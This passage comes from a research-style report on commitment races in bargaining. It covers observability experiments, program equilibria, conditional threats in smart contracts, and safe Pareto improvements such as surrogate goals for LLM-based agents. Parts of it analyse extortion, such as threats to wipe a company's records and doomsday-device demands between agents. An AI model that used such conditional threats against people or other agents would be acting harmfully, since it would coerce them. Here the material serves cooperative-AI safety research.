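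When the second player didn't look, neither demand depended on the other, as with two updateless agents. This worked well because nearly everyone expected an equal split. Chicken has no such obvious compromise, and agents from different backgrounds may not share one. The players also needed several rounds to learn, largely from their earlier earnings. Poulsen and Roos contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann on firms choosing their output. In that experiment, many participants chose to go second although going early was always better, and this changed only slowly.

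In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) studied a different kind of ignorance, about how an offer affects the other side. Their 592 participants in Cologne each played once. A proposer offered one of two options, and a responder could accept it or leave both with nothing. The first option gave the proposer €6. Chance determined which of two cases applied. In one, the first option was better for the responder too. In the other, it gave the responder only €1, while the second option would have split the money almost equally. The responder always knew which case applied.

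The share of responders willing to accept the €1 was 69% when the proposer also knew and 94% when the proposer had no way of knowing. The selfish offer was therefore worth about €4.10 to an informed proposer and €5.60 to an uninformed one.

In other versions, the proposer could choose whether to find out. Responders accepted the €1 from 58% of proposers who had chosen not to know and from 40% of those who had found out. Only 12 responders in the unfavourable case faced a proposer who had chosen not to know, so this difference could easily be due to chance. In another version, attempts to find out failed half the time, so a responder couldn't tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried to find out. Responders then accepted the €1 from 68% of ignorant proposers, again compared with 40% of informed ones. That difference is more convincing, but still not statistically significant by the usual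 standard.

These responders were judging whether the proposer meant to be unfair, and intent matters less to an agent that cares only about its payoff, so the experiment is weaker evidence about commitment than the Copenhagen one. But it suggests that people who would resent a deliberate blindfold may put up with one that could be accidental.

### Does ignorance get harder to keep?

The Copenhagen players could avoid seeing a demand by choosing not to look at a screen. An agent that predicts well has more to avoid because, as Soto points out, even thinking about an opponent's incentives is a very rough simulation of that opponent. The better an agent reasons, the more it will learn from such thoughts, whether it wants to or not.

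*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* doubts that agents can avoid imagining their rivals accurately. Its author once thought avoiding this would be extremely easy, because real agents come from complicated processes such as evolution, which nobody simulates by accident. But an opponent that wants to lead can adopt a policy so simple that anyone who thinks about the opponent at all will guess it.

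An imperfect blindfold can still work. By the earlier figures on prediction, a driver who is known to go Straight unless they detect a commitment can make the other swerve as long as the blindfold fails to hide a commitment less than about 82% of the time. If the loss from a crash were 98 instead of 8, the blindfold would work even if it failed 97% of the time. But if both drivers adopt this plan and neither blindfold fails, they crash.

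Ignorance also has to be credible. A driver can show the other driver a blindfold, but an AI system would have to show that it had not run a simulation anywhere, including on a computer that nobody else knows about. The less compute a simulation takes, the harder this is to believe. If the opponent wrongly believes that the driver has looked, it goes Straight and expects the driver to swerve, just as it would if it didn't know about the blindfold.

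An updateless agent avoids the first difficulty, since it can know everything about its opponent and still not respond, but it doesn't avoid the second. DiGiovanni thinks it is a big assumption that an agent could follow an updateless policy when the stakes are high, and another that it could convince others it would. An opponent that doubts either will commit anyway, and the updateless agent must then crash or give way.

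## Does being first matter less when commitments are easier to see?

Most formal models imply that the gain from committing first usually grows as finished commitments become easier to see. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who throws out the steering wheel needs the other driver to notice. But openness can weaken the first mover if it reveals intentions, because others may be able to respond before the commitment is made.

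### How a tiny error can remove the advantage

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader's advantage disappears if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads the leader's choice. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, which we can read as two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader picks the row.

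| | Small | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Normal** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Normal earns the leader one more than Large whatever the follower does. If the follower can't see the leader's choice, it therefore expects Normal and chooses Normal too, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the choice perfectly, it answers Large with Small, so the leader chooses Large and gets 5 while the follower gets 2. The gain from committing is 1 (5 rather than 4), and the gain from being first rather than second is 3 (5 rather than 2).

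Now suppose that the follower misreads the leader's choice one time in a hundred, and that everyone expects the leader to choose Large. If the follower sees Normal, it concludes that it misread, because it is already certain of Large, and it still plays Small. But then the leader can switch to Normal and get 6, so it won't choose Large. If everyone expects Normal instead, the follower plays Normal even when it sees Large, so the leader has no reason to choose Large.

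The only equilibrium in which both firms make a definite choice is therefore the one from simultaneous play. Bagwell showed that this holds generally, however small the error, as long as any choice could be mistaken for any other and the follower always has a single best response.

Chicken is less vulnerable, because the leader's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium when both drivers choose at once. If the follower expects the leader to go Straight, it swerves whatever it sees, and the leader gets 3. But the reverse outcome is also still an equilibrium. A follower who is certain that the leader will swerve goes Straight even after seeing the steering wheel fly out of the window, because it assumes that it saw wrong. A leader who foresees this has to keep the wheel and swerve. If the follower could see perfectly, the leader could make it swerve by throwing out the wheel.

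### Restoring the advantage with a little doubt

Bagwell's argument depends on the follower being certain of the leader's choice. Suppose the leader in the output game chooses Large 99% of the time and Normal 1% of the time. When the follower sees Normal, it is equally likely to be a real Normal or a misread Large, so the follower is willing to choose at random. If the follower then plays Small about 49% of the time, the leader expects 4.99 from either choice. This is also an equilibrium, and it gives the leader nearly as much as it would get with perfect visibility.

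| Follower sees correctly | Leader expects | Follower expects | Gain from committing | Gain from being first rather than second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 99% | 4.99 | 2.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| 90% | 4.88 | 2.10 | 0.88 | 2.78 |
| 80% | 4.67 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 2.47 |
| 50% to just under 75% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists only if the follower observes the leader's move correctly at least three times in four. Below that accuracy, only the equilibrium from simultaneous play remains. Both gains grow as the follower's accuracy improves.

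A follower can often observe more accurately by looking again. Conitzer notes that models of security patrols usually treat the defender as a leader because an attacker can watch many patrols before acting. In the output game, if a follower with a 10% error rate looks three times and goes by the majority, it is wrong only 2.8% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. If the leader knows this, the extra looks lower the follower's payoff from 2.10 to 2.03.

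In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens proved that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the leader's favourite outcome when the error is small, and argued that rational players would choose it over the others. But in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger found that with more players, some outcomes that occur under perfect visibility can disappear with the slightest error, although at least one remains unless the payoffs have a special structure. In *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (2009), Bhaskar found that when the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, no equilibrium under imperfect visibility comes close to the perfect-visibility outcome.

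Researchers also disagree about whether players would reach the favourable equilibrium. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied populations of leaders and followers that learn from experience or copy whoever does well. In most of their models, play can settle on the equilibrium where the leader has no advantage, and in some it always does. For instance, with a 1% error rate, populations of more than 100 that rarely experiment spend almost all their time at that equilibrium in the long run. Play always settles on the leader's favourite outcome only if agents continuously move towards the best response to everyone else's current behaviour, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

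Private information makes the favourable outcome easier to reach. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies leaders who know something about themselves that the follower doesn't, such as their costs. Different kinds of leader then make different choices, so the follower can learn from observing them. If the observation error is small, every equilibrium is close to the outcome under perfect visibility, except where different kinds of leader make the same choice.

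We can see why by adding some stubborn leaders to Bagwell's example. Suppose one leader in ten always chooses Large, and the follower can't tell which leaders these are. Even if all the others choose Normal, a follower who misreads the leader's move 1% of the time and sees Large can be about 92% sure that the leader chose Large, so it plays Small. An ordinary leader then expects a payoff of 4.98 from Large and 4.02 from Normal, so the equilibrium in which moving first gives no advantage no longer exists. In the only remaining equilibrium, ordinary leaders choose Large about 99% of the time.

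*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues from results like Maggi's that Bagwell's problem should rarely arise in practice, because real followers are almost never certain what a leader will do. They may be wrong about its preferences, beliefs or rationality. This seems right for most human leaders, but the smallest doubt isn't always enough to prevent the problem. In the example with stubborn leaders, they have to be more common than errors. If only one leader in a thousand were stubborn, a follower with a 1% error rate would still dismiss an unexpected Large as a mistake.

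Bagwell's problem could therefore return among agents that know each other's habits very well but can't check each other's choices as reliably. It would not arise if the follower simulated the leader accurately, because the follower's prediction would then change whenever the leader's choice did.

### Followers who have to pay to look

Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found much the same problem as Bagwell when a follower can see the leader's choice perfectly but has to pay to look. A follower that is already certain of the leader's choice won't pay even a small amount to confirm it. The leader realises this, so it chooses as it would if the follower couldn't see.

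Again, there is an equilibrium that restores the leader's advantage if looking lowers the follower's payoff only slightly. Suppose it lowers that payoff by 0.1 in Bagwell's example. The leader chooses Large 90% of the time. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays Small without looking. The leader gets 5, exactly as with free and perfect observation, and the follower gets 2.1. If looking lowered the follower's payoff by only 0.01, the leader would choose Large 99% of the time and still get 5, but the follower would get 2.01, so easier observation doesn't help the follower here.

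This solution needs a leader that is willing to randomize between two quite different choices, and in games with a continuous range of choices such equilibria often don't exist. *The Fragility of Commitment*, a later paper by Morgan and Várdy, shows that in standard models of firms competing on output or price, any small cost of looking at the leader's choice gives both firms the same payoffs as if that choice were invisible.

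In the output example from the first section, a leader who makes 6 units earns 18, because the follower responds by making 3. But if the follower makes 3 without checking the leader's output, the leader can cut its own output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. The follower knows this, so the firms go back to making 4 units and earning 16 each.

The value of commitment can also depend on what the follower sees. Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, compared contests in which the follower can pay to see how hard the leader tried with tournaments in which it can pay to see how effective that effort was. The value of commitment vanished in the contests but survived in the tournaments. A likely reason is that a follower can work out the leader's effort without looking, but not how effective it was.

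The value of commitment also depends on how the follower gets its information. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the follower can pay more for a more precise view of the leader's move. This contest has an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and the leader earns more than it would if the follower saw everything for free.

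### Followers who see only some of the time

The problem changes again if the follower sees the leader's choice either perfectly or not at all. A follower who sees the choice has no reason to doubt it, and the leader knows that some followers will respond to it.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze a game in which each firm gets 6 if both choose normal output, while a leader who visibly commits to a large output gets 7 and leaves the follower with 2. If the follower sees the leader's choice up to two thirds of the time, the leader doesn't commit and each gets 6. If the follower sees it at least three quarters of the time, the leader always commits. Between these points, the leader commits two times in three, and its expected payoff rises from 6 to 7. Earlier work they review found that with a much wider range of possible outputs, the leader's gain rises gradually with the chance that the follower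 sees its choice.

The follower does worse because the leader knows the follower is likely to see its choice, as with Brams's omniscient driver. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer take this point from the game theorist Abraham Neyman. Actually seeing the choice still helps the follower, who averages 3.33 between the two thresholds when it sees the choice and 2.67 when it doesn't.

### Do people ignore what they see?

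*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin, with a game structured like Bagwell's example. A leader who committed successfully got 4.80 marks and the follower got 2.40. In the simultaneous-play outcome, the leader got 3.20 and the follower got 4.80.

In the sessions with errors, leaders wrote their choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. They then drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the correct choice or a wrong one on the envelope for the follower to see before sealing it. Three groups of 40 students played five rounds each, one group at each error rate (0%, 1% and 10%), and another 22 students played ten rounds at 10%. Nobody played with the same partner twice.

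The last two columns of the table, which follow from the reported outcomes, give leaders' average earnings in marks.

| Error rate | Leader's favourite outcome | Simultaneous-play outcome | Leaders who committed earned | Leaders who didn't earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 22% | 4.47 | 3.34 |
| 1% | 74% | 13% | 4.45 | 3.95 |
| 10%, five rounds | 47% | 40% | 4.55 | 3.79 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 61% | 24% | 4.35 | 3.80 |

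When the label showed that the leader had committed, followers in the sessions with errors gave the defiant response in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). That is slightly less often than in the session without errors, where about 10% of followers defied a commitment they had seen for certain. If the students had followed Bagwell's reasoning, they would have learned to ignore the label.

Leaders took longer to learn to commit when the error rate was 10%. Only 10 of the 31 leaders committed in the first round, compared with 15 of 20 when there was no error. By the final round of the ten-round session, 9 of 11 were committing. At a 1% error rate, 19 of 20 leaders committed in the last round. Fewer did so when there was no error, which Huck and Müller think may be partly due to boredom, since some students who had understood the game seemed to try the other option for a change.

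Later experiments found an effect in the same direction. In *Noisy leadership*, by Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002), followers saw the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see it, but they didn't fully exploit their position, and followers who saw it produced slightly more than their best response. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also describe an experiment by Morgan and Várdy in which followers had to pay to look. Leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap but lost it when looking was expensive.

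These results are good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for people, who mostly take a signal at face value, but weaker evidence about agents that reason more strictly. *The Fragility of Commitment* also found that commitment regains its value in theory if players tend towards the best choice but sometimes make mistakes. An agent that never makes mistakes, and expects none from others, doesn't get this benefit and has to rely on the kind of uncertainty Maggi described.

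Taking signals at face value is riskier in Chicken. If a follower who misreads a committed leader goes Straight, a 10% error rate removes the leader's gain from committing, just as a follower who refuses to yield one time in ten does. Here too, the leader benefits when its commitment is easier to see.

### Intentions that show too early

In all these models, the leader's choice is final before anyone can see it. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider choices that may leak while the other side can still respond. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Each must discuss its decision with its board, so the other firm may hear of it in time to sue as well.

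Suppose the reward for suing is 1 and the cost of being sued is 10. If a firm expects to be sued only when its own plan leaks, it gains from suing only if the chance of a leak is below 10%. Above that, both firms can hold back, and each gets 0 instead of the −9 it would get if both sued. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

In Chicken, the prospect of being noticed after a commitment is final doesn't deter a driver from making it, because the other driver will still swerve. But a driver who sees the other about to throw out their steering wheel can throw out their own first.

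Suppose one driver tries to commit, and the other notices in time with probability a. If the second driver notices, they commit first, and the first driver has to swerve and gets 1. Otherwise the first driver's commitment goes ahead, and the second driver sees it with probability v. As in the earlier example about prediction, the first driver then expects 1.9 + 1.1v. The expected gain from trying to commit, compared with not trying, is therefore 1.1v(1 − a) − 0.9a.

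| Intention noticed in time | Finished commitment seen | Gain from trying to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 0.55 |
| Never | Always | 1.10 |
| 25% | Always | 0.60 |
| 50% | Always | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Always | Always | −0.90 |

If others always see finished commitments, trying to commit stops being worthwhile when they notice the intention in time in more than 55% of cases. If intentions are as easy to see as finished commitments, the limit is about 18%, and even below it the gain from trying to commit never exceeds 0.01. A would-be leader therefore does best to prepare in secret and reveal the commitment only once it is final.

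When drivers can see each other's intentions, whoever commits still gets 3 and the other gets 1, so the gain from being first rather than second is still 2. But starting to commit may give the other driver the lead, and if both drivers know this, they may prefer to wait.

The calculation also stops after one response. The first driver might see the second driver's hand on the wheel, which would be a reason to hurry. Halpern and Pass avoided modelling leaks in this way because the chain of leaks and responses has no limit. It also becomes unclear what it means to intend something that one would revise after the next leak.

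They instead start from what each player believes the other would do if the player changed plans. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses the same approach, with a set probability that the other player detects the change. Such beliefs can support restraint but don't have to. When Halpern and Pass allow any beliefs about how others would respond, they can rule out an option only if its best possible result is worse than another option's worst. This rules out neither option in Chicken, because going Straight could bring 3, more than the 1 that swerving guarantees, and swerving could bring 2, more than the −8 that going Straight risks.

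A commitment may also be visible to some agents and hidden from others. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, developed a way to represent this, which can be applied to the design of safe AI systems. In earlier models of the same type, either everyone or no one could see a change to the game before choosing a policy. If a driver meets one opponent who can see the missing steering wheel and another who can't, committing gains 1.1 against the first and nothing against the second. An opponent who can watch the driver's preparations might get rid of their own wheel first.

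## Do conditional commitments remove the advantage of being first?

Drivers who can read each other's commitments can also make their own depend on what they read. For example, a driver might commit to swerving if the other driver has also committed to swerve, and to going straight otherwise. If both drivers make such commitments at the same moment, neither has the advantage of being first. But if one can commit first, being able to attach conditions often makes going first more valuable than it would be without them.

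### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that this allows cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each player submits the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

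The same idea works in Chicken. Suppose both drivers submit a program that swerves if the two programs' texts are identical and otherwise goes Straight. Both swerve, and each gets 2. Against this program, a driver who submits "always swerve" gets 1, and one who submits "always Straight" crashes, so committing to Straight by throwing out the steering wheel gains nothing.

Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space is enough to make two would-be cooperators defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other player's program and copies its response. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation hits the 1% chance and cooperates. Every level above it then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld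 and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs of this kind, which treat opponents that act alike the same way, even if their code differs. Other programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a player doesn't need an unusual decision theory to use any of these methods, because handing in the program causes the other program to respond well.

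None of these conditional commitments protects against an opponent who wasn't expecting it. For example, a program that copies its opponent will go Straight 99% of the time against a driver who submitted "always Straight", and both will crash whenever it does.

### Which outcome will they choose?

Tennenholtz's method can support many other outcomes. Each player's program carries out an agreed plan if the two programs' texts match, and otherwise holds the other player to its guaranteed minimum, which is the highest payoff a player can secure against an opponent trying to minimize it. Any plan that gives each player at least this minimum is then an equilibrium, as long as the plan doesn't need the players to coordinate their random choices.

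*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removed that last restriction. In one example, two players each decide whether to fight for a prize. A player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither fights, they get nothing. If they randomise separately, with the same probability of fighting, they can expect at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight or both hold back. If they toss a single coin to decide which of them fights, they can expect 5 each.

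The two players can get the effect of a coin toss without a trusted person to toss the coin. They agree that one of them wins if the numbers they choose match and the other wins if they differ, and then each seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. A player who picks at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other picks.

Conditions can also be circular. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than the resulting action. In their divorce example, each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types, so the conditions aren't circular, and both spouses can do well by hiring flexible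 lawyers.

In Chicken, the guaranteed minimum is 1, which a driver can always get by swerving. Conditional commitments can therefore support payoffs of 2 each, or 3 for either driver and 1 for the other. The theorem doesn't specify which of these outcomes the drivers should choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think parties who can talk beforehand will probably choose the same contract. But if each driver hands in a program that gives that driver the 3 and goes Straight whenever the other program's text differs from its own, the texts won't match and the drivers will crash.

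Agents that can read each other's code can still end up in conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting, an example we can adapt to Chicken. Suppose each driver expects the other to hand in a program that goes Straight unless the opponent's code is "always Straight", in which case it swerves. This conditional program is tempting because it exploits anyone who yields and avoids a crash with anyone who can't. The best reply to it is "always Straight", which earns 3. If the only other possibility is that the opponent also hands in "always Straight", a driver will choose "always Straight" when it is more than 82% confident of meeting the conditional program. If both drivers are that confident, they both hand in "always Straight" and crash.

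### What if one player can commit first?

In these models, players submit their programs at the same time. In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) instead let players commit in a fixed order, and let each player make its action depend on what later players do. They proved that with such commitments, committing first is never worse than committing second in two-player games.

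An unconditional commitment doesn't always help the leader, as matching pennies showed. But a leader who wins when the coins match can make a conditional commitment to show whatever the follower shows, and so always win the penny.

Conditions can also make an existing advantage much larger. In the output example from the first section, suppose the leader commits to making 5.9 units if the follower makes 0.1, and 12 otherwise, which would drive the price to zero. The follower earns 0.6 by complying and nothing by refusing. If it complies, the leader earns 35.4, almost twice as much as before.

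| Game | Unconditional commitment: leader, follower | Conditional commitment: leader, follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Output competition | 18, 9 | 35.4, 0.6 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 97, 101 | 101, 97 |
| Matching pennies | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the leader promises to name 99 if the follower names 100, and threatens to name 2 otherwise. Conditional commitments don't change the outcome in Chicken, because an unconditional commitment already gives the leader its best outcome.

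These leaders need a way to carry out the commitment after the follower has chosen, such as a program. Harrenstein and colleagues show that, given this, there is always an efficient solution, meaning one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. *Sequential commitment games* reports that two players can make commitments in an order that guarantees an efficient outcome, though this fails for some games with four players. An efficient outcome can still leave the follower with little, as in the output example, where the follower gets 0.6.

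With three players, it can be better to let someone else go first. In one of Harrenstein and colleagues' games, two players have identical preferences, but only one of them can make a strong threat against the third. These two get 2 each if the one with the strong threat commits first and the other commits last, but 1 each if the one with the weak threat commits first.

### Commitments about commitments

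A leader may also be able to control which commitments the follower makes. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on the content of other people's commitments. They have in mind smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a ledger shared between many computers). On most blockchains, everyone can read these contracts, and a contract's creator no longer controls it after releasing it.

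The paper's simplest example needs only one commitment. One agent has a coin and chooses whether to give it to a second agent, who can then start a nuclear war that destroys both. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because the second agent wouldn't start a war over it. If the second agent can first release a contract that starts the war unless the owner hands over the coin, the owner hands it over.

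Landis and Schwartzbach then consider the letters in which each British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and commits first, ordering its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must either give up the deterrent or provoke an attack. If Britain commits first, it can promise not to order retaliation as long as the enemy doesn't either, and threaten to attack otherwise.

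The same tactic can work against a follower who plans to resist. A leader who commits first can threaten to punish the follower for binding itself to refuse, a threat that Parfit's slave owner did not make. The leader's contract doesn't have to interpret the follower's. It can require the follower to release one particular text and check for an exact match, as in Tennenholtz's program.

In earlier work, Landis and Schwartzbach applied this to people bidding for space in the next block of a blockchain. The bidder who commits first can get a place for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining places. The other bidders benefit too, because they avoid bidding against each other, but the miner loses the payments it would have collected from them.

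### Which games are unaffected?

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding conditional commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game easily meets this condition if all the players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it without them. Chicken is not resilient, since whoever commits first gets the payoff of 3. A fast algorithm can check resilience in two-player games where the players see every earlier move, but the problem is computationally hard with more players.

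Two schemes for safe online trade show how much the details matter. In one, the buyer and the seller of a digital item each put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, a contract checks the item against a digital fingerprint the seller published beforehand. If the item is correct, the buyer loses their deposit.

Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 30. In an honest trade, the buyer gains 40. But a seller who commits first can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer then gains only 10 by giving in, because they get the item but lose the deposit, and gains nothing by refusing.

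The seller earns the same as in an honest trade, so this attack appeals only to a seller who will hurt the buyer when it costs nothing, as Landis and Schwartzbach assume. It also depends on the buyer, who is the follower, being able to make binding commitments, so that ability leaves the buyer worse off. A buyer without it would accept the right item when it arrived, and the seller would have nothing to demand.

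In the other scheme, an outside arbiter settles disputes and sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forced a dispute over a correct item would risk its own money, because the arbiter might wrongly side with the buyer. With suitable deposits, this scheme is resilient.

Giving a friendly third party the power to commit may not help the victim of a threat. If the third party commits first, it can sometimes defeat the threat with one of its own, but Landis and Schwartzbach prove that it can't restore the original outcome if it commits last. By then everyone else's commitments are fixed, so the third party would know it would have to carry out whatever it threatened.

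### Rewarding a readable counterpart

An agent can also use conditions to make cooperation attractive. Suppose Alice's program first looks for a fair plan that Bob's program would also accept, such as both swerving. It follows that plan if it finds one, and otherwise falls back on a policy like Yudkowsky's, under which Bob can expect slightly less than he would have got from the plan Alice considers fair.

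Bob then does best by making it obvious that he will play his part. This reverses the usual incentive in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to see how stubborn they are. The earlier objections to relying on refusal still apply, because Bob has to write his program with Alice's in mind and the two need compatible ideas of fairness.

### Making conflict less costly

Safe Pareto improvements avoid the argument about fairness by leaving each side's demands unchanged and making disagreement less harmful. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives simulated conflict as one example. Two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent. Two countries that would have fought over a territory could also hold a lottery for it, with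 odds that match each side's chance of winning the war.

Another example is a surrogate goal, which *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes as a second thing an agent cares about as much as its original goal. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to wipe a company's records unless the company's AI pays. The company could make the AI care as much about a worthless file. If the blackmailer threatens the file instead, the AI is equally likely to pay, and if it refuses, the company loses only the file. To give the blackmailer a reason to switch, the Center suggests making the AI care slightly more about the file than about the records. The blackmailer also has to believe that the AI cares about the file.

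These changes should improve the outcome of a collision, provided that the drivers don't become more aggressive. They aren't meant to remove the leader's advantage. In Chicken, the leader would still get 3 and the follower 1.

That proviso matters. Suppose the drivers fit automatic brakes that stop both cars in time if both go Straight, so that each gets 0 instead of −8. If they still go Straight one time in ten, each driver's expected payoff rises from 1.9 to 1.98. But the brakes make going Straight less risky, so in the new symmetric equilibrium the drivers do it half the time, and each expects only 1.5.

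| Payoff if both go Straight | How often each goes Straight | Chance that both do | Each expects | Each would expect at the old 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 10% | 1% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| −3 | 20% | 4% | 1.8 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.98 |

The brakes also raise the gain from committing, from 1.1 to 1.5, because the leader still gets 3 while drivers who choose simultaneously get less.

The same effect occurs in a commitment race. In the earlier version, where both drivers can commit at every step, they collide 10% of the time. With the brakes, each driver commits with probability 2/3 per step, and they collide half the time. Each driver's expected payoff is 1 in both cases, so the extra collisions cancel the entire benefit of the brakes. If the drivers kept committing at the old rate, each would have an expected payoff of 1.8.

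A sensible driver will therefore agree to the brakes only if the other driver won't take advantage of them. The Center calls one version of this condition "participation independence". An agent meets it if it makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. For the drivers, this means going Straight no more often against someone with brakes than against someone without them.

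A driver could meet this condition and still leave an opponent who refuses the brakes worse off. Suppose a driver expects everyone to have brakes, and so goes Straight half the time against anybody. An opponent who refused the brakes would then do best to swerve, for an expected payoff of 1.5 instead of 1.9. To rule this out, the Center proposes "foreknowledge independence", which requires an agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. The Center hasn't settled whether agents would need this stronger condition before agreeing to an improvement.

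### Keeping the incentives the same

The players can try to change all the payoffs together so that neither choice becomes more tempting, instead of having to trust each other not to become more aggressive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) do this with token games in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The players write their choices on paper, and binding commitments determine what they do in reality. They can agree to this even if each expects to win, whereas a driver confident of getting 3 has no reason to accept a coin toss worth 2.

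In their version of Chicken, a driver who goes Straight alone gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if they crash, each gets −9. One driver can also concede, which gives that driver 0 and the other 8. Nobody would normally choose to concede, but doing so produces the highest total payoff. By committing to use this option and share the proceeds, the players can replace each payoff with half its original value plus 2.5. A driver who goes Straight alone still gets 5, but the other now gets 3. Both swerving gives each 4, and both choosing Straight gives each −2. In the symmetric equilibrium of either game, each driver goes Straight one time in six, so the commitment doesn't make drivers more aggressive.

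The drivers in this report's example have no spare option, because every outcome except a crash gives them a total of 4, the most they can have. Any rule that multiplies a driver's payoffs by one number and adds another must therefore leave the 1, the 2 and the 3 unchanged, so it can't change the −8 either, and payments between the drivers don't help.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can provide the missing flexibility in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies. Suppose the drivers' payoffs are in money, and they agree never to actually crash. If both write Straight, they both swerve, and each gets 2 but pays the outsider 10, which leaves −8, as in a real crash. Since both write Straight one time in a hundred, the outsider expects to receive 0.2 and can pay each driver 0.1 in advance. This raises every payoff by 0.1, so the drivers have no reason to write Straight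 more often, and each expects 2 instead of 1.9. The gain from committing is still 1.1. However, the outsider has to trust that the drivers haven't secretly agreed never to write Straight at the same time.

### When would agents agree to renegotiate?

DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that choose programs based on their beliefs about their opponents. Each program contains a default program and a proposal for improving on bad outcomes. If both programs allow renegotiation, they compute what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and their proposals match, they carry out the proposal. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

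In an example from the Center, two agents negotiate over a successor's values. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. If both are willing to renegotiate, they can keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will want to use a program of this kind if it prefers to renegotiate when its expected payoff is the same either way, and is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each will also accept any improvement until its payoff reaches the lowest it could get in an efficient outcome. In Chicken that payoff is 1, the same as for yielding. An opponent who holds out gets no more from this fallback than from yielding, so offering it shouldn't reward holding out.

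A guarantee of 1 is much better than a crash but less than the 1.9 that the drivers expect without it. If each driver gets 1 when both go Straight, going Straight is never worse than swerving, and it is better whenever the other driver swerves. Drivers who count on the fallback may therefore both go Straight and get 1. The Center has identified a related flaw in one of the paper's algorithms, which offers the fallback to anyone willing to renegotiate, however aggressively. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

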